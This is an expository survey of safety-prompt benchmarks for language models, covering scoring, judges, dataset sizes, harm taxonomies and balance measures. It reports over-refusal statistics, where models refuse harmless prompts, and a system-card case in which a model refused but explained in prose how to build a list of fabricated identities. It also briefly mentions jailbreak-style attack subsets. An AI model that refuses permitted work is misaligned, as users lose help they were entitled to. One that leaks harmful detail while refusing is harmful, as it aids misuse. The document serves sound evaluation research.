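# Safety-prompt benchmarks for language models: size, harm categories, balance and augmentation

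## What a safety-prompt benchmark contains and how it is scored

Researchers and developers use safety-prompt benchmarks to test whether a language model responds safely. Language models are systems that write text in reply to text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each benchmark is a collection of requests sorted by kind of harm, typically including fraud, self-harm, hate and weapons. A tester sends each request to the model, has the reply judged safe or unsafe, and reports the share of unsafe replies. AI companies cite these results in the system cards they publish with new models, and auditors use them when advising on deployment. According to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the results also increasingly feed into risk assessment under the EU's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST.

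The number of safety datasets has grown quickly. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 144 open text datasets, using a broad definition of safety that includes social bias and ethical values. Nine date from 2020 or earlier, and 59 from 2024 alone. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use a simple pass/fail rate as their main or only measure.

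### From prompt to score

A safety-prompt benchmark consists of safety prompts, which are requests written or collected to test whether a model responds safely. A mild, invented example is: "I wasn't ill last week, but write me a doctor's note saying I had flu so I still get paid." The dataset's makers assign each prompt to a harm category, a class of unsafe content or conduct. This one would most obviously go under fraud. The full list of categories is the dataset's taxonomy, and taxonomies differ in how finely they divide harms. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses 12 categories in three groups. It has no separate category for fraud, which it includes under "nonviolent crimes" with theft, drug offences and hacking.

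The tester then sends the prompt to the models under test and records each response. Suppose model A declines in one sentence, model B declines to forge the note but offers to draft an honest message to the employer, and model C writes the note with an invented clinic and diagnosis. A judge labels each response safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort text) or another language model. In this example, the judge labels the responses from A and B safe and the response from C unsafe. The score summarizes these labels over the whole set.

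Each prompt has a harm category, but annotators label the response. Under the *AILuminate* guidelines, human annotators assess only the response, however objectionable the request, and mark it as unacceptable if it breaks the policy of any category, without deciding which one. If model C had signed the note with a real doctor's name and home address, the response would also have been a privacy violation, although the prompt is categorized as fraud. A breakdown of results by category therefore groups responses by what the prompts asked for, which may differ from the policy a response broke.

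Benchmarks also define "unsafe" differently. One set of judge instructions, in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), counts a response as compliance if it gives harmful, actionable help, and as safe if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague. Other judges require much less to count a response as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell split each of five benchmarks into a prompt set and a scorer (the judge with its instructions and threshold), and tried every combination on 13 open models. They generated each response once and gave the same text to all five scorers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as a failure, put the unsafe share at 0.974. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, put it at about 0.12, and the other three fell between 0.29 and 0.45. Each judge may be applying its own rule correctly, but a score from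 one benchmark's prompts and another's scorer is not comparable with the published figures of either.

### Test sets, training sets and toolkits

Lists of safety benchmarks often mix four kinds of resource. A fixed test set, such as SimpleSafetyTests, is a closed list of prompts that every model receives in the same form. A training or moderation dataset, such as BeaverTails, holds labelled pairs of prompts and responses that developers use to train a model to answer safely or a classifier to recognise unsafe text. A multimodal test set, such as SafeBench, combines text with other inputs like images, because a bland sentence can become a harmful request when paired with a certain image. A toolkit is software that runs tests on datasets that mostly come from elsewhere. *WALLEDEVAL* (Gupta, Yau and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such toolkit, WalledEval, with more than 35 datasets. The toolkit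 sends prompts from a dataset to a model, passes the responses to a judge, and turns the judge's labels into a score.

Benchmark sizes can count different things, which matters when comparing them. A dataset of prompt-response pairs may have far more rows than prompts, because it can repeat a prompt with different responses. A toolkit's size is the number of datasets it contains. Multimodal tests have both prompts and images to count. In *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons reports 59,624 test prompts and 477 test images for its whole family of benchmarks.

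The distinction between training and test datasets is loose in practice, because people often use datasets for purposes other than the original one. *Safety Mid-Training*, for example, uses BeaverTails as a test alongside datasets that were designed for testing. Most open datasets are intended for testing. Of the 144 that Röttger and colleagues catalogued, 112 are intended only for evaluation, and six consist of good model conversations for use in training. Their catalogue excludes multimodal datasets.

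### Coverage and balance

Coverage is how much of a stated range of harms, wordings or languages a dataset contains at all. Balance is how evenly the prompts are spread over the categories of a given taxonomy. A dataset can have either without the other, as two invented sets of 60 prompts show. Suppose that the tester cares about six harms:

| Harm | Prompts in set A | Prompts in set B |
|---|---|---|
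| Fraud | 20 | 50 |
| Harassment | 20 | 2 |
| Privacy | 20 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 2 |
| Weapons | 0 | 2 |
| Drugs | 0 | 2 |

Set A divides its prompts evenly among three categories, but these cover only three of the tester's six harms. Set B covers all six, but five out of six of its prompts concern fraud. Set A therefore needs new categories, while set B needs more prompts about the other five harms or fewer about fraud.

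AILuminate's official test set is evenly balanced across harm categories but limited in what it covers. It contains 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of its 12 categories. Its first release was in English only. The prompts imitate naive users and users with a basic grasp of AI safety, but not expert attackers who adjust each attempt to the model's last reply. MLCommons states these limits, but many benchmark developers do not. Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed specify which risks they leave out, and that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance.

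Nobody can check a claim about coverage without a stated range, even if the benchmark's scores are consistent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can produce the same result repeatedly while under-covering its subject. For example, a model could pass set A every week for a year without the tester learning anything about how it responds to prompts on self-harm.

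### The failure rate and its two averages

The failure rate is the share of safety prompts that draw an unsafe response. If category $k$ contains $n_k$ prompts and $u_k$ of them draw unsafe responses, the failure rate of that category is

$$f_k = \frac{u_k}{n_k}$$

There are two common ways to turn the rates of $K$ categories into a single figure. The pooled average puts all the prompts together:

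$$P = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_K}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K}$$

The category average is the mean of the categories' own failure rates:

$$C = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_K}{K}$$

Suppose a model fails on 5 of the 50 fraud prompts in set B, and on one of the two prompts in each of the other five categories. The pooled average is 10 failures out of 60, or 16.7%. The category average is (10% + 5 × 50%) / 6, or 43.3%. The two differ because the pooled average weights each category by its share of the prompts, $n_k/N$, where $N$ is the total number of prompts, while the category average gives each category a weight of $1/K$. When all the categories are the same size, as in set A, these weights are equal and so are the two averages.

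Some published scores count safe responses instead of failures. The "Harm-score" in WalledEval is, despite its name, the share of *safe* responses to unsafe prompts, so higher is better and the failure rate is 100% minus the score. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is also a "safe completion rate". AILuminate converts its failure rates into five grades. On MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page, "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference built from two small open models. Such a grade can change when the reference changes, even if the model stays the same.

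Some leaderboards also average scores across datasets, as HELM Safety does by reporting one normalised mean over five. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, broke that mean down by dataset and found that models passed on average 67% of the items in HarmBench and between 92% and 94% in three others. Two models with the same overall score can therefore behave quite differently on a particular kind of request.

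However it is averaged, a failure rate describes the prompts in the set, not the probability that an ordinary user will get a harmful answer. Yu and colleagues recommend calling it an "observed frequency" for that reason. OpenAI built its main test from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the test's error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Why refusal alone is an incomplete measure

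Counting refusals without judging harm can make a model look less safe than it is. Refusal means declining an unsafe request, and compliance means giving content that substantially helps with it. Many responses do neither. For example, a strict refusal detector might not count Model B's offer of an honest message to the employer. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) had this problem when it ran the 100 unsafe prompts of SimpleSafetyTests with a classifier that looked for refusals. Anthropic's models got low refusal rates because they directed users to support resources, which the classifier recorded as engaging with the request even though the responses did not comply.

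The opposite error also occurs. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a user who repeatedly asked for a list of political supporters with fabricated identities. The model kept declining, but in its refusals it explained in prose how to construct such a list. Counting refusals would score this exchange as a success. Some judges avoid the problem by labelling refusal and harm separately, as does WildGuard, the classifier in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026).

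Even with a perfect count of refusals, a benchmark made up only of unsafe prompts cannot detect over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that refuses everything would pass every prompt in such a benchmark, even though it would be useless. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark of risky and adversarial questions, states that its refusal figures do not estimate over-refusal on normal requests.

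XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test built for this purpose. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, and each type resembles unsafe requests in a different way. Some prompts use words with two meanings, as in "killing" a computer process. Others place violent words in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime, or request private details about a fictional character. The test also has 200 unsafe contrasts, made by changing the safe prompts as little as possible, for example by replacing the computer process with a person. Most safe prompts have their own contrast, but in the discrimination and privacy types two safe prompts share one, so there are fewer unsafe prompts than safe ones.

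Each half catches a model that the other would pass. A model that answers everything gets a perfect result on the safe prompts, and one that refuses everything gets a perfect result on the contrasts. Röttger and colleagues labelled the responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, the last for responses that mix the two. The models in their 2023 test are long out of date, but the results show well how the halves work together:

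| Model | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full refusal | Unsafe prompts: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |

Llama 2 looks slightly better than GPT-4 on the unsafe prompts alone, but it fully refused about six times as many safe prompts. Mistral without a system prompt (a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation) looks almost ideal on the safe prompts only because it answered nearly everything, including 64% of the unsafe prompts in full.

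The two Mistral rows suggest a trade-off, since the safety instruction raised refusals on both halves. However, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found practically no correlation (r = −0.032) between the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of toxic prompts that draw unsafe output. On OR-Bench, a later and much larger over-refusal benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still produced unsafe output on 11.70% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Making a given model stricter may well reduce its helpfulness somewhat, but a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe.

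XSTest's prompts are short single questions in English, and it includes the unsafe half as a check on the safe half, not as a full safety test. The unsafe half has also become easy. It is one of the three datasets on which the models in HELM Safety now pass more than 90% of items. The paired design is still useful. To test its coding agent for misuse, Anthropic runs 61 malicious prompts and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, ten times each, and publishes both results. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones, while Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%.

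## Comparing the published datasets by size and number of categories

The advertised size of BeaverTails is far larger than its number of prompts. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BEAVERTAILS*, give its size as 333,963 question-answer pairs, but that figure includes repeated annotations of the same pair. The number of different requests is about one twentieth of it:

| What is counted in BeaverTails | Number | Average per prompt |
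|---|---|---|
| Annotated pairs, including repeats | 333,963 | 19.8 |
| Different prompt-response pairs | 99,734 | 5.9 |
| Different prompts | 16,851 | 1 |

The relevant measure of a dataset's size depends on its use. A developer training a classifier benefits from several responses to the same prompt and labels from several people for each response. A tester who sends the prompts to a new model does not need the stored responses, and so can use at most 16,851 prompts.

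### How BeaverTails came about

Ji and colleagues took their prompts from a pool of more than 28,000, drawn from two existing collections. One was a set of conversations, published by Anthropic, in which people tried to provoke an AI assistant into harmful replies. The other was a 2023 safety assessment of Chinese language models. They kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context where a question seemed too short or incomplete. The prompts average fewer than 14 words.

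The first release had 30,207 pairs and 7,774 prompts. Its responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that did poorly in the team's safety comparison. Ji and colleagues sampled from it with high randomness to get several different responses to the same prompt. Three quarters of the prompts in this release have three responses each. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's models for detecting unsafe text, also names Alpaca-7B as the source of the responses in the larger release's test split.

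More than 70 crowdworkers annotated the pairs in two stages. They first checked each pair against 14 harm categories and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the responses to each prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. An earlier single-stage process produced many unusable rankings because annotators disagreed about what makes a harmless answer to a harmful question. Splitting the task raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Even so, crowdworkers in the larger release agreed on the safe or unsafe label only 81.68% of the time, so the same pair can appear as safe in one row and unsafe in another.

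These labels describe a prompt and its response together. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for judging text against a written policy, notes that a harmful prompt followed by a refusal can count as safe in BeaverTails, whereas many moderation datasets consider the prompt's intent. The 55.36% of rows labelled unsafe is therefore not the share of unsafe prompts. The harm categories also apply to prompt-response pairs, and one pair can have several. Dividing the 16,851 prompts by the 14 categories would not show how many prompts concern a particular harm, such as privacy.

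### One name for several tests

Results reported on BeaverTails can come from different tests. The larger release has a test split of about 33,400 annotated pairs, while *Granite Guardian* uses a test set of 3,021 samples. Both are suited to testing judges, because each pair already has a response and a human label. Ji and colleagues used 140 prompts, ten for each harm category, and collected new responses from four language models to compare them.

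BeaverTails also has a separate evaluation set of 700 unsafe prompts across the same 14 categories, an average of 50 per category. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used this set to study how fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task, affects safety. They also wanted prompts from the test split, but it contains both harmless and malicious requests, so they had GPT-4o sort its prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, and drew 500 at random from the harmful group. They checked 100 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 78.

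Unrelated teams have used the name SafeBench for different benchmarks, so a citation should give the authors and year as well as the name. This comparison covers the multimodal test that Ying, Liu and colleagues introduced in *SafeBench* (2024), which has 2,300 text-image pairs in 23 risk scenarios, grouped under eight headings. Each scenario has exactly 100 pairs because the team had language models generate 1,000 candidate requests per scenario and kept the 100 with the highest scores. Another SafeBench has 500 questions on ten topics and accompanies FigStep, an attack that puts harmful instructions into images. A third tests self-driving vehicles in simulation.

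WalledEval is a toolkit, so it has no single size or taxonomy. Some of the datasets it hosts are very small. HIXSTEST, a Hindi test of over-refusal, has 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts, and SGXSTEST has 100 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts set in Singaporean culture. The toolkit also hosts CatQA, which has 550 harmful questions. According to *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), these fall into 11 categories of 50, each with five subcategories of ten.

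A "WalledEval score" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the dataset. Gupta and colleagues ran two Mistral models on several of the hosted benchmarks with the same judge. On AdvBench, Mixtral 8x7B gave safe responses to 85.71% of the prompts and Mistral Large to 62.31%. On CatQA the order reversed, with 62.73% for Mixtral and 77.09% for Mistral Large.

### Small sets written by hand

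*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is the smallest dataset in this comparison, with 100 English prompts for quickly finding critical weaknesses. It covers five harm areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal and highly regulated items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. One author drafted the prompts, the others revised them, and at least three people checked each one. None of the prompts came from an existing dataset or a real conversation.

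The paper's results list 20 prompts per area, which is the correct figure and fits the total of 100. The passage on limitations mentions ten, probably because each area has ten questions asking for information or advice and ten instructions to do something.

Vidgen and colleagues tested 11 open and 4 closed models, each with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. Three trained annotators labelled all 3,000 responses and were unanimous on 92% of them. Overall, 20% of the responses were unsafe. The rate was 27% for open models and 2% for closed ones. Without a system prompt, the unsafe rate ranged from 0% for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B to 69% for Dolly v2. The safety prompt reduced the average rate from 25% to 16%, although Dolly's rose slightly.

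Two of these now outdated models had already passed every prompt in 2023, so the set could not show whether one was safer than the other. Vidgen and colleagues note that a perfect result does not prove that a model poses no risk. They intended the set as a first check, to be followed by others.

SORRY-Bench has more than four times as many prompts and divides harms much more finely. In *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe a base set of 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. They wrote most of these themselves and adapted a smaller number from ten earlier datasets, including SimpleSafetyTests. An earlier version had one more category, impersonation, which they removed because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less fulfilled such requests.

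SORRY-Bench's advertised size of 9,200 prompts includes 20 rewordings of each of its 440 base prompts, among them misspellings, slang and translations into five languages. These 8,800 variants test whether a model responds consistently when the wording changes, but they add no new harmful requests.

The 44 categories in SORRY-Bench range from crimes to unqualified legal advice. Xie and colleagues consider the first 24 more prominent and invite developers to leave out any that their own policies permit. Two published scores may therefore cover different categories, even if they come from the same version of the benchmark.

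### Larger sets built from other datasets or by models

Few teams write tens of thousands of prompts by hand. Those that build the larger collections mostly reuse existing datasets, generate new prompts with language models, or do both.

PKU-SafeRLHF is a sibling project of BeaverTails. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SAFERLHF*, report 265,000 labelled pairs, fewer than the 333,963 rows of BeaverTails, but 44,600 prompts, more than two and a half times as many as BeaverTails. Two language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, covering each harm category separately. The team chose this method partly because collecting prompts from the internet, as for BeaverTails, can leave some categories with very few. The dataset has 19 harm categories and also grades unsafe pairs as minor, moderate or severe. Like BeaverTails, it is mainly for training models and classifiers.

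*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combines questions from public datasets with questions generated by a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned to produce harmful text. They removed duplicates and harmless questions, then had three language models assign the public questions to categories, keeping a label only when all three agreed. The labels matched those of human annotators in 94.3% of sampled cases. The resulting base set has about 21,000 questions in 66 categories, grouped into 16 tasks and six broad domains.

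The 30,000 entries often quoted for SALAD-Bench include three further subsets that reuse requests from the base set: 5,000 questions rewritten with attack methods, 200 with defensive instructions, and about 4,000 multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues made roughly 240,000 attack versions from about 4,000 base questions and kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe responses most often. In the multiple-choice subset, each sampled question appears twice, once asking for the safe answers and once for the unsafe ones.

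*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws its list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and arranges it in four levels with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Language models drafted prompts for each of the 314 narrowest categories, and human experts revised them until each category had five to ten. The team then produced two variants of each prompt, one in an uncommon dialect and one that appeals to an authority.

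The dataset from Zeng and colleagues contains 5,694 prompts, but only about a third are distinct requests. Their diagram of the process shows 1,873 base prompts, an average of six per category. Counting each base prompt and its two variants gives 5,619 prompts, 75 fewer than the stated total.

SafetyFlowBench is the most automated of the datasets. In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used seven AI agents to build it in four days from a pool of two million harmful texts. Almost half of the pool came from existing datasets, including BeaverTails, SALAD-Bench and AIR-Bench, and the rest came from language models and websites. The agents sorted, reworded and translated the texts, and removed those that were too similar to each other. They also discarded every prompt that did not produce an unsafe response from a random selection of models.

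Keeping only prompts that some model had already failed left 23,446 prompts in 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. This filter makes the benchmark harder, so failure rates will be higher than on an unfiltered set, even if both cover the same harms. The same applies to SALAD-Bench's attack subset.

### The datasets side by side

The table below lists these datasets and AILuminate's official test set. "Unique prompts" excludes repeated annotations, additional responses and reworded variants where the published figures allow it. An asterisk means the language listed is that of the published examples.

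| Dataset | Date | Purpose | Counting unit and total | Unique prompts | Categories | Prompts per category | Balanced by design | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 2023 | Test | 100 prompts | 100 | 5 | 20 | Yes | English |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | Training, moderation | 333,963 annotated pairs | 16,851 | 14 | Not reported | No | English* |
| BeaverTails evaluation set | 2023 | Test | 700 prompts | 700 | 14 | Average 50 | Not reported | English* |
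| SafeBench | 2024 | Multimodal test | 2,300 text-image pairs | 2,300 | 23 | 100 | Yes | English* |
| WalledEval | 2024 | Toolkit | Over 35 datasets | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Several |
| SALAD-Bench | 2024 | Test | About 30,000 questions | About 21,000 | 66 | At least 200 | Minimum size only | English* |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 2024 | Test | 5,694 prompts with variants | 1,873 | 314 | 5–10 | Roughly | English* |
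| SORRY-Bench | 2025 version | Test | About 9,200 prompts with variants | 440 | 44 | 10 | Yes | English; variants in five others |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2025 | Training, moderation | 265,000 labelled pairs | 44,600 | 19 | Not reported | Not reported | English* |
| AILuminate official test | 2025 | Test | 12,000 prompts | 12,000 | 12 | 1,000 | Yes | English at first release |
| SafetyFlowBench | 2025 | Test | 23,446 prompts | 23,446 | 51 | Average 460 | No | Eight used in construction |

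A dataset with more rows does not necessarily have more distinct requests. SALAD-Bench's base set has about a sixteenth as many rows as BeaverTails but more distinct questions. SORRY-Bench has over 60% more rows than AIR-Bench but less than a quarter as many base prompts. The column of unique prompts can also overstate the number of distinct requests, because two prompts can be worded differently and still ask for the same thing.

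The figures for different datasets cannot simply be added up, because many share material. BeaverTails and SALAD-Bench both draw on Anthropic's conversations, and SafetyFlowBench draws on both BeaverTails and SALAD-Bench. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. A tester who runs several benchmarks may therefore send some requests more than once.

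The number of categories involves a trade-off with their size. If a dataset has $N$ prompts and files each under one of $K$ categories, the average category contains

$$\bar{n} = \frac{N}{K}$$

prompts. SORRY-Bench has 4.4 times as many prompts as SimpleSafetyTests but 8.8 times as many categories, so each category is half the size. A single unsafe response changes a category's failure rate by 5 percentage points in SimpleSafetyTests and by 10 in SORRY-Bench. In an AIR-Bench category with six base prompts the change would be almost 17 points, compared with 0.1 in AILuminate. SORRY-Bench can show a developer that a model may have a problem with a very specific kind of request, but ten prompts are a thin basis for saying how serious it is.

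The SimpleSafetyTests results show this effect clearly. Without a system prompt, Falcon 40B failed on 5% of the child abuse prompts and on none in the other four areas. That 5% is one unsafe response, although it looks like a specific weakness and Vidgen and colleagues point it out.

Category counts are also comparable only at the same level of detail. AIR-Bench has 314 categories at its narrowest level and four at its broadest, one fewer than SimpleSafetyTests. A taxonomy with several levels lets testers choose the level of detail. At the level of 45 categories, AIR-Bench has an average of about 127 prompts per category, including variants, which is far more workable than the 18 at the narrowest level. However, a broader category's average can hide a problem with one narrow risk.

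Nor does a longer list of categories guarantee proportionally wider coverage. Zeng and colleagues checked three earlier benchmarks against AIR-Bench's 45 mid-level categories:

| Benchmark | Its own categories | AIR-Bench categories covered, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7 | 12 |
| HEx-PHI | 11 | 23 |
| SALAD-Bench | 66 | 32 |

SALAD-Bench has six times as many categories as HEx-PHI but covers only nine more of the 45. Many of its extra categories subdivide harms that HEx-PHI already includes. None of the three covers automated decision-making, such as having a model decide who gets a loan, although regulators in the EU, the United States and China all address it. The comparison favours AIR-Bench because its prompts were written to fit this list. The benchmarks could rank differently against a list drawn up for another purpose, such as protecting children who use chatbots.

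The balance column also needs careful reading. Li and colleagues aimed for a balanced dataset, but they guarantee only a minimum of 200 questions per category in SALAD-Bench. That minimum accounts for 13,200 of the 21,000 questions, and the remaining 7,800 or so may be spread very unevenly. SafetyFlowBench is uneven at the top level, where its seven dimensions range from 1,069 prompts on child and sexual content to 7,552 on toxicity. Zhu and colleagues partly correct for this by averaging the scores for the seven dimensions.

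SimpleSafetyTests is probably enough for a first check of a new model, and a person can read all 100 responses. A developer who wants to compare failure rates across harms needs larger categories of similar size, which AILuminate offers for text and SafeBench for text with images. AIR-Bench suits a developer who has to find where a model falls short of specific regulations. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are better used as sources of training data, or of prompts for a new test, than as tests themselves.

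### Which datasets developers use

Röttger and colleagues also examined which safety datasets developers used in practice. To build their catalogue, they put a list of 44 datasets online in January 2024 and asked for additions on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more. They then followed the references in the papers behind these 95 datasets and found another 49. They preferred this to a keyword search, which would have returned thousands of results and still missed relevant datasets whose papers never mention "safety". Two authors reviewed each candidate. The search ended on December 17, 2024, and they acknowledge that it probably missed some datasets.

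The sample for studying how the datasets are used was the 50 highest-ranked entries on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models, as of July 25, 2024. These entries corresponded to 29 model releases, all from companies. The accompanying publications reported at least one quantitative safety result for 16 of the releases and none for the other 13. Eleven of the 16 were tested on undisclosed proprietary data, and three of those 11 were tested on no other data.

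Only 13 releases reported results on any open safety dataset. Between them they used 14 datasets, six of which appeared just once. These were the most common:

| Dataset | What it tests | Releases reporting it, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common human falsehoods | 8 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answering questions | 6 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Responses to varied attempts to provoke harm | 3 |
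| ToxiGen | Toxic text completions | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic text completions | 3 |

All five datasets date from 2020 or 2022, and none is in the comparison above, although BeaverTails took some of its prompts from AnthropicRedTeam. In the two toxicity datasets, the model has to continue a piece of text, which is not how people use a chatbot. Developers often presented TruthfulQA, the most popular of the five, as a test of capability instead of safety. The newer and larger collections had evidently made little difference to what companies published when they released a model.

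Nine popular benchmark suites also had few datasets in common. Together they used 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite. TruthfulQA was in four suites, and five other datasets, including XSTest and BBQ, were in three each.

These counts describe public documents from mid-2024 and cannot show what companies tested internally. This report has no comparable count for 2026, but cases such as OpenAI's main safety test for GPT-6 Astra suggest that proprietary data still matters a great deal.

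Open datasets have a clearer role in research and in building judges. *Granite Guardian* and *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on a model for detecting unsafe text, both include BeaverTails in their lists of datasets. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined four sets of prompts into a test of 1,840 unsafe prompts: the BeaverTails evaluation set, 500 BeaverTails prompts they had selected, SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts and the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest. They found that the choice of benchmark or judge could change conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

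Combining datasets makes a test less dependent on any one of them, but a pooled average weights each dataset by its number of prompts. BeaverTails supplies 1,200 of these 1,840 prompts, or 65%, while SORRY-Bench, with three times as many categories, supplies 24%. The pooled average would therefore mostly reflect how a model handles BeaverTails prompts.

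## Measuring how evenly the categories are filled

Many datasets come with a total prompt count and a list of categories, but not the number of prompts in each category. To measure how balanced such a dataset is, a tester has to remove duplicate prompts, choose a taxonomy, assign every prompt to a category, count the prompts in each, and compute a measure of balance from the counts.

Duplicates come first because repeats, such as the many rows per prompt in BeaverTails, can make a thin category look full.

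A dataset's own taxonomy is enough for checking that dataset, but comparing several datasets requires a shared taxonomy. *ReasoningShield* (2025), which presents a model for detecting unsafe content in other models' written reasoning, used two methods to move items into a new taxonomy. For AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench, the team matched old categories to new ones with a fixed correspondence. For BeaverTails and JailbreakBench, a language model, Qwen-72B, classified each item individually, so items from one old category could go into several new ones. A fixed correspondence is quick and easy to repeat, but it fails when an old category is broader than the new ones. For example, SimpleSafetyTests has one area for illegal and highly regulated items, so a fixed correspondence can't separate its prompts about drugs from those about weapons. Classifying prompts individually solves this problem, but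 the model can misclassify some of them.

The tester also needs a rule for prompts that fit two categories. Empty categories should stay in the list, since leaving them out makes a dataset look more balanced than it is.

### Three measures of balance

Suppose that category $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ prompts, so that its share is $p_k = n_k/N$. The simplest measure is the largest-to-smallest ratio:

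$$R = \frac{\max_k n_k}{\min_k n_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means all the categories are the same size. The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on only two categories and is undefined if one is empty.

Normalised entropy uses all the shares. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how uncertain someone would be about the category of a prompt drawn at random:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

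An empty category contributes zero to the sum. Entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ categories are equal, so dividing by this maximum gives a measure between 0 (every prompt in one category) and 1 (perfect balance):

$$E = \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

The effective number of categories expresses the same entropy in a more intuitive unit:

$$D = e^{H}$$

The effective number of categories is the number of equally sized categories that would have the same entropy as the dataset. A dataset split evenly across ten categories has an effective number of 10, and one with nearly all its prompts in a single category has an effective number close to 1.

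Take a dataset with four categories, holding 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of the prompts. The ratio is 70/3, or 23.3. The entropy is the sum of four terms:

| Share $p_k$ | $-p_k \ln p_k$ |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.250 |
| 20% | 0.322 |
| 7% | 0.186 |
| 3% | 0.105 |
| Total | 0.863 |

The maximum for four categories is $\ln 4 = 1.386$, so the normalised entropy is 0.863/1.386, or 0.62. The effective number is $e^{0.863}$, or 2.4, so the dataset is about as varied as one with two or three equally filled categories. Another common definition of the effective number, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives 1.9 here, so a published figure should include its formula.

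The same formulas give different scores to the two invented sets in the first section. Over the tester's six harms, set A, which fills three of them equally, has a normalised entropy of 0.61 and an effective number of exactly 3. Set B, with 50 of its 60 prompts on fraud, has a normalised entropy of 0.40 and an effective number of 2.1. Set B scores lower on both measures even though it covers twice as many harms, so a measure of balance can't replace a list of the empty categories.

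### An audit of ten earlier datasets

Before building SORRY-Bench, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) did such a count on ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SimpleSafetyTests. No two used the same categories. One dataset had a single category for illegal activity, while another separated tax fraud from illegal drug use. Only a few contained requests for legal advice or political campaigning.

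To build a shared taxonomy, the team first pooled the categories of the earlier datasets and split the broad ones, replacing "illegal activities" with narrower classes such as fraud and animal-related crimes. They then used GPT-4 to sort the prompts from the ten datasets into this draft taxonomy. The instructions listed every class, ending with "Others" for requests that were neutral, unclear or hard to place.

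Four of the researchers read every prompt that GPT-4 had put under "Others" and discussed whether to add a class for it or subdivide an existing one. They repeated the sorting and the review until all four agreed the taxonomy needed no more changes. The final taxonomy has 44 classes in four domains: 5 for hate speech, 19 for help with crimes or torts (civil wrongs), 15 for potentially inappropriate topics and 5 for potentially unqualified advice.

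GPT-4 classified 3,656 prompts from the ten datasets, an average of 83 per class, but the distribution was far from even:

| Over-represented | Under-represented |
|---|---|
| System intrusion (hacking) | Self-harm |
| Fraud | Animal-related crimes |
| Sexual content generation | Violations of personal information |
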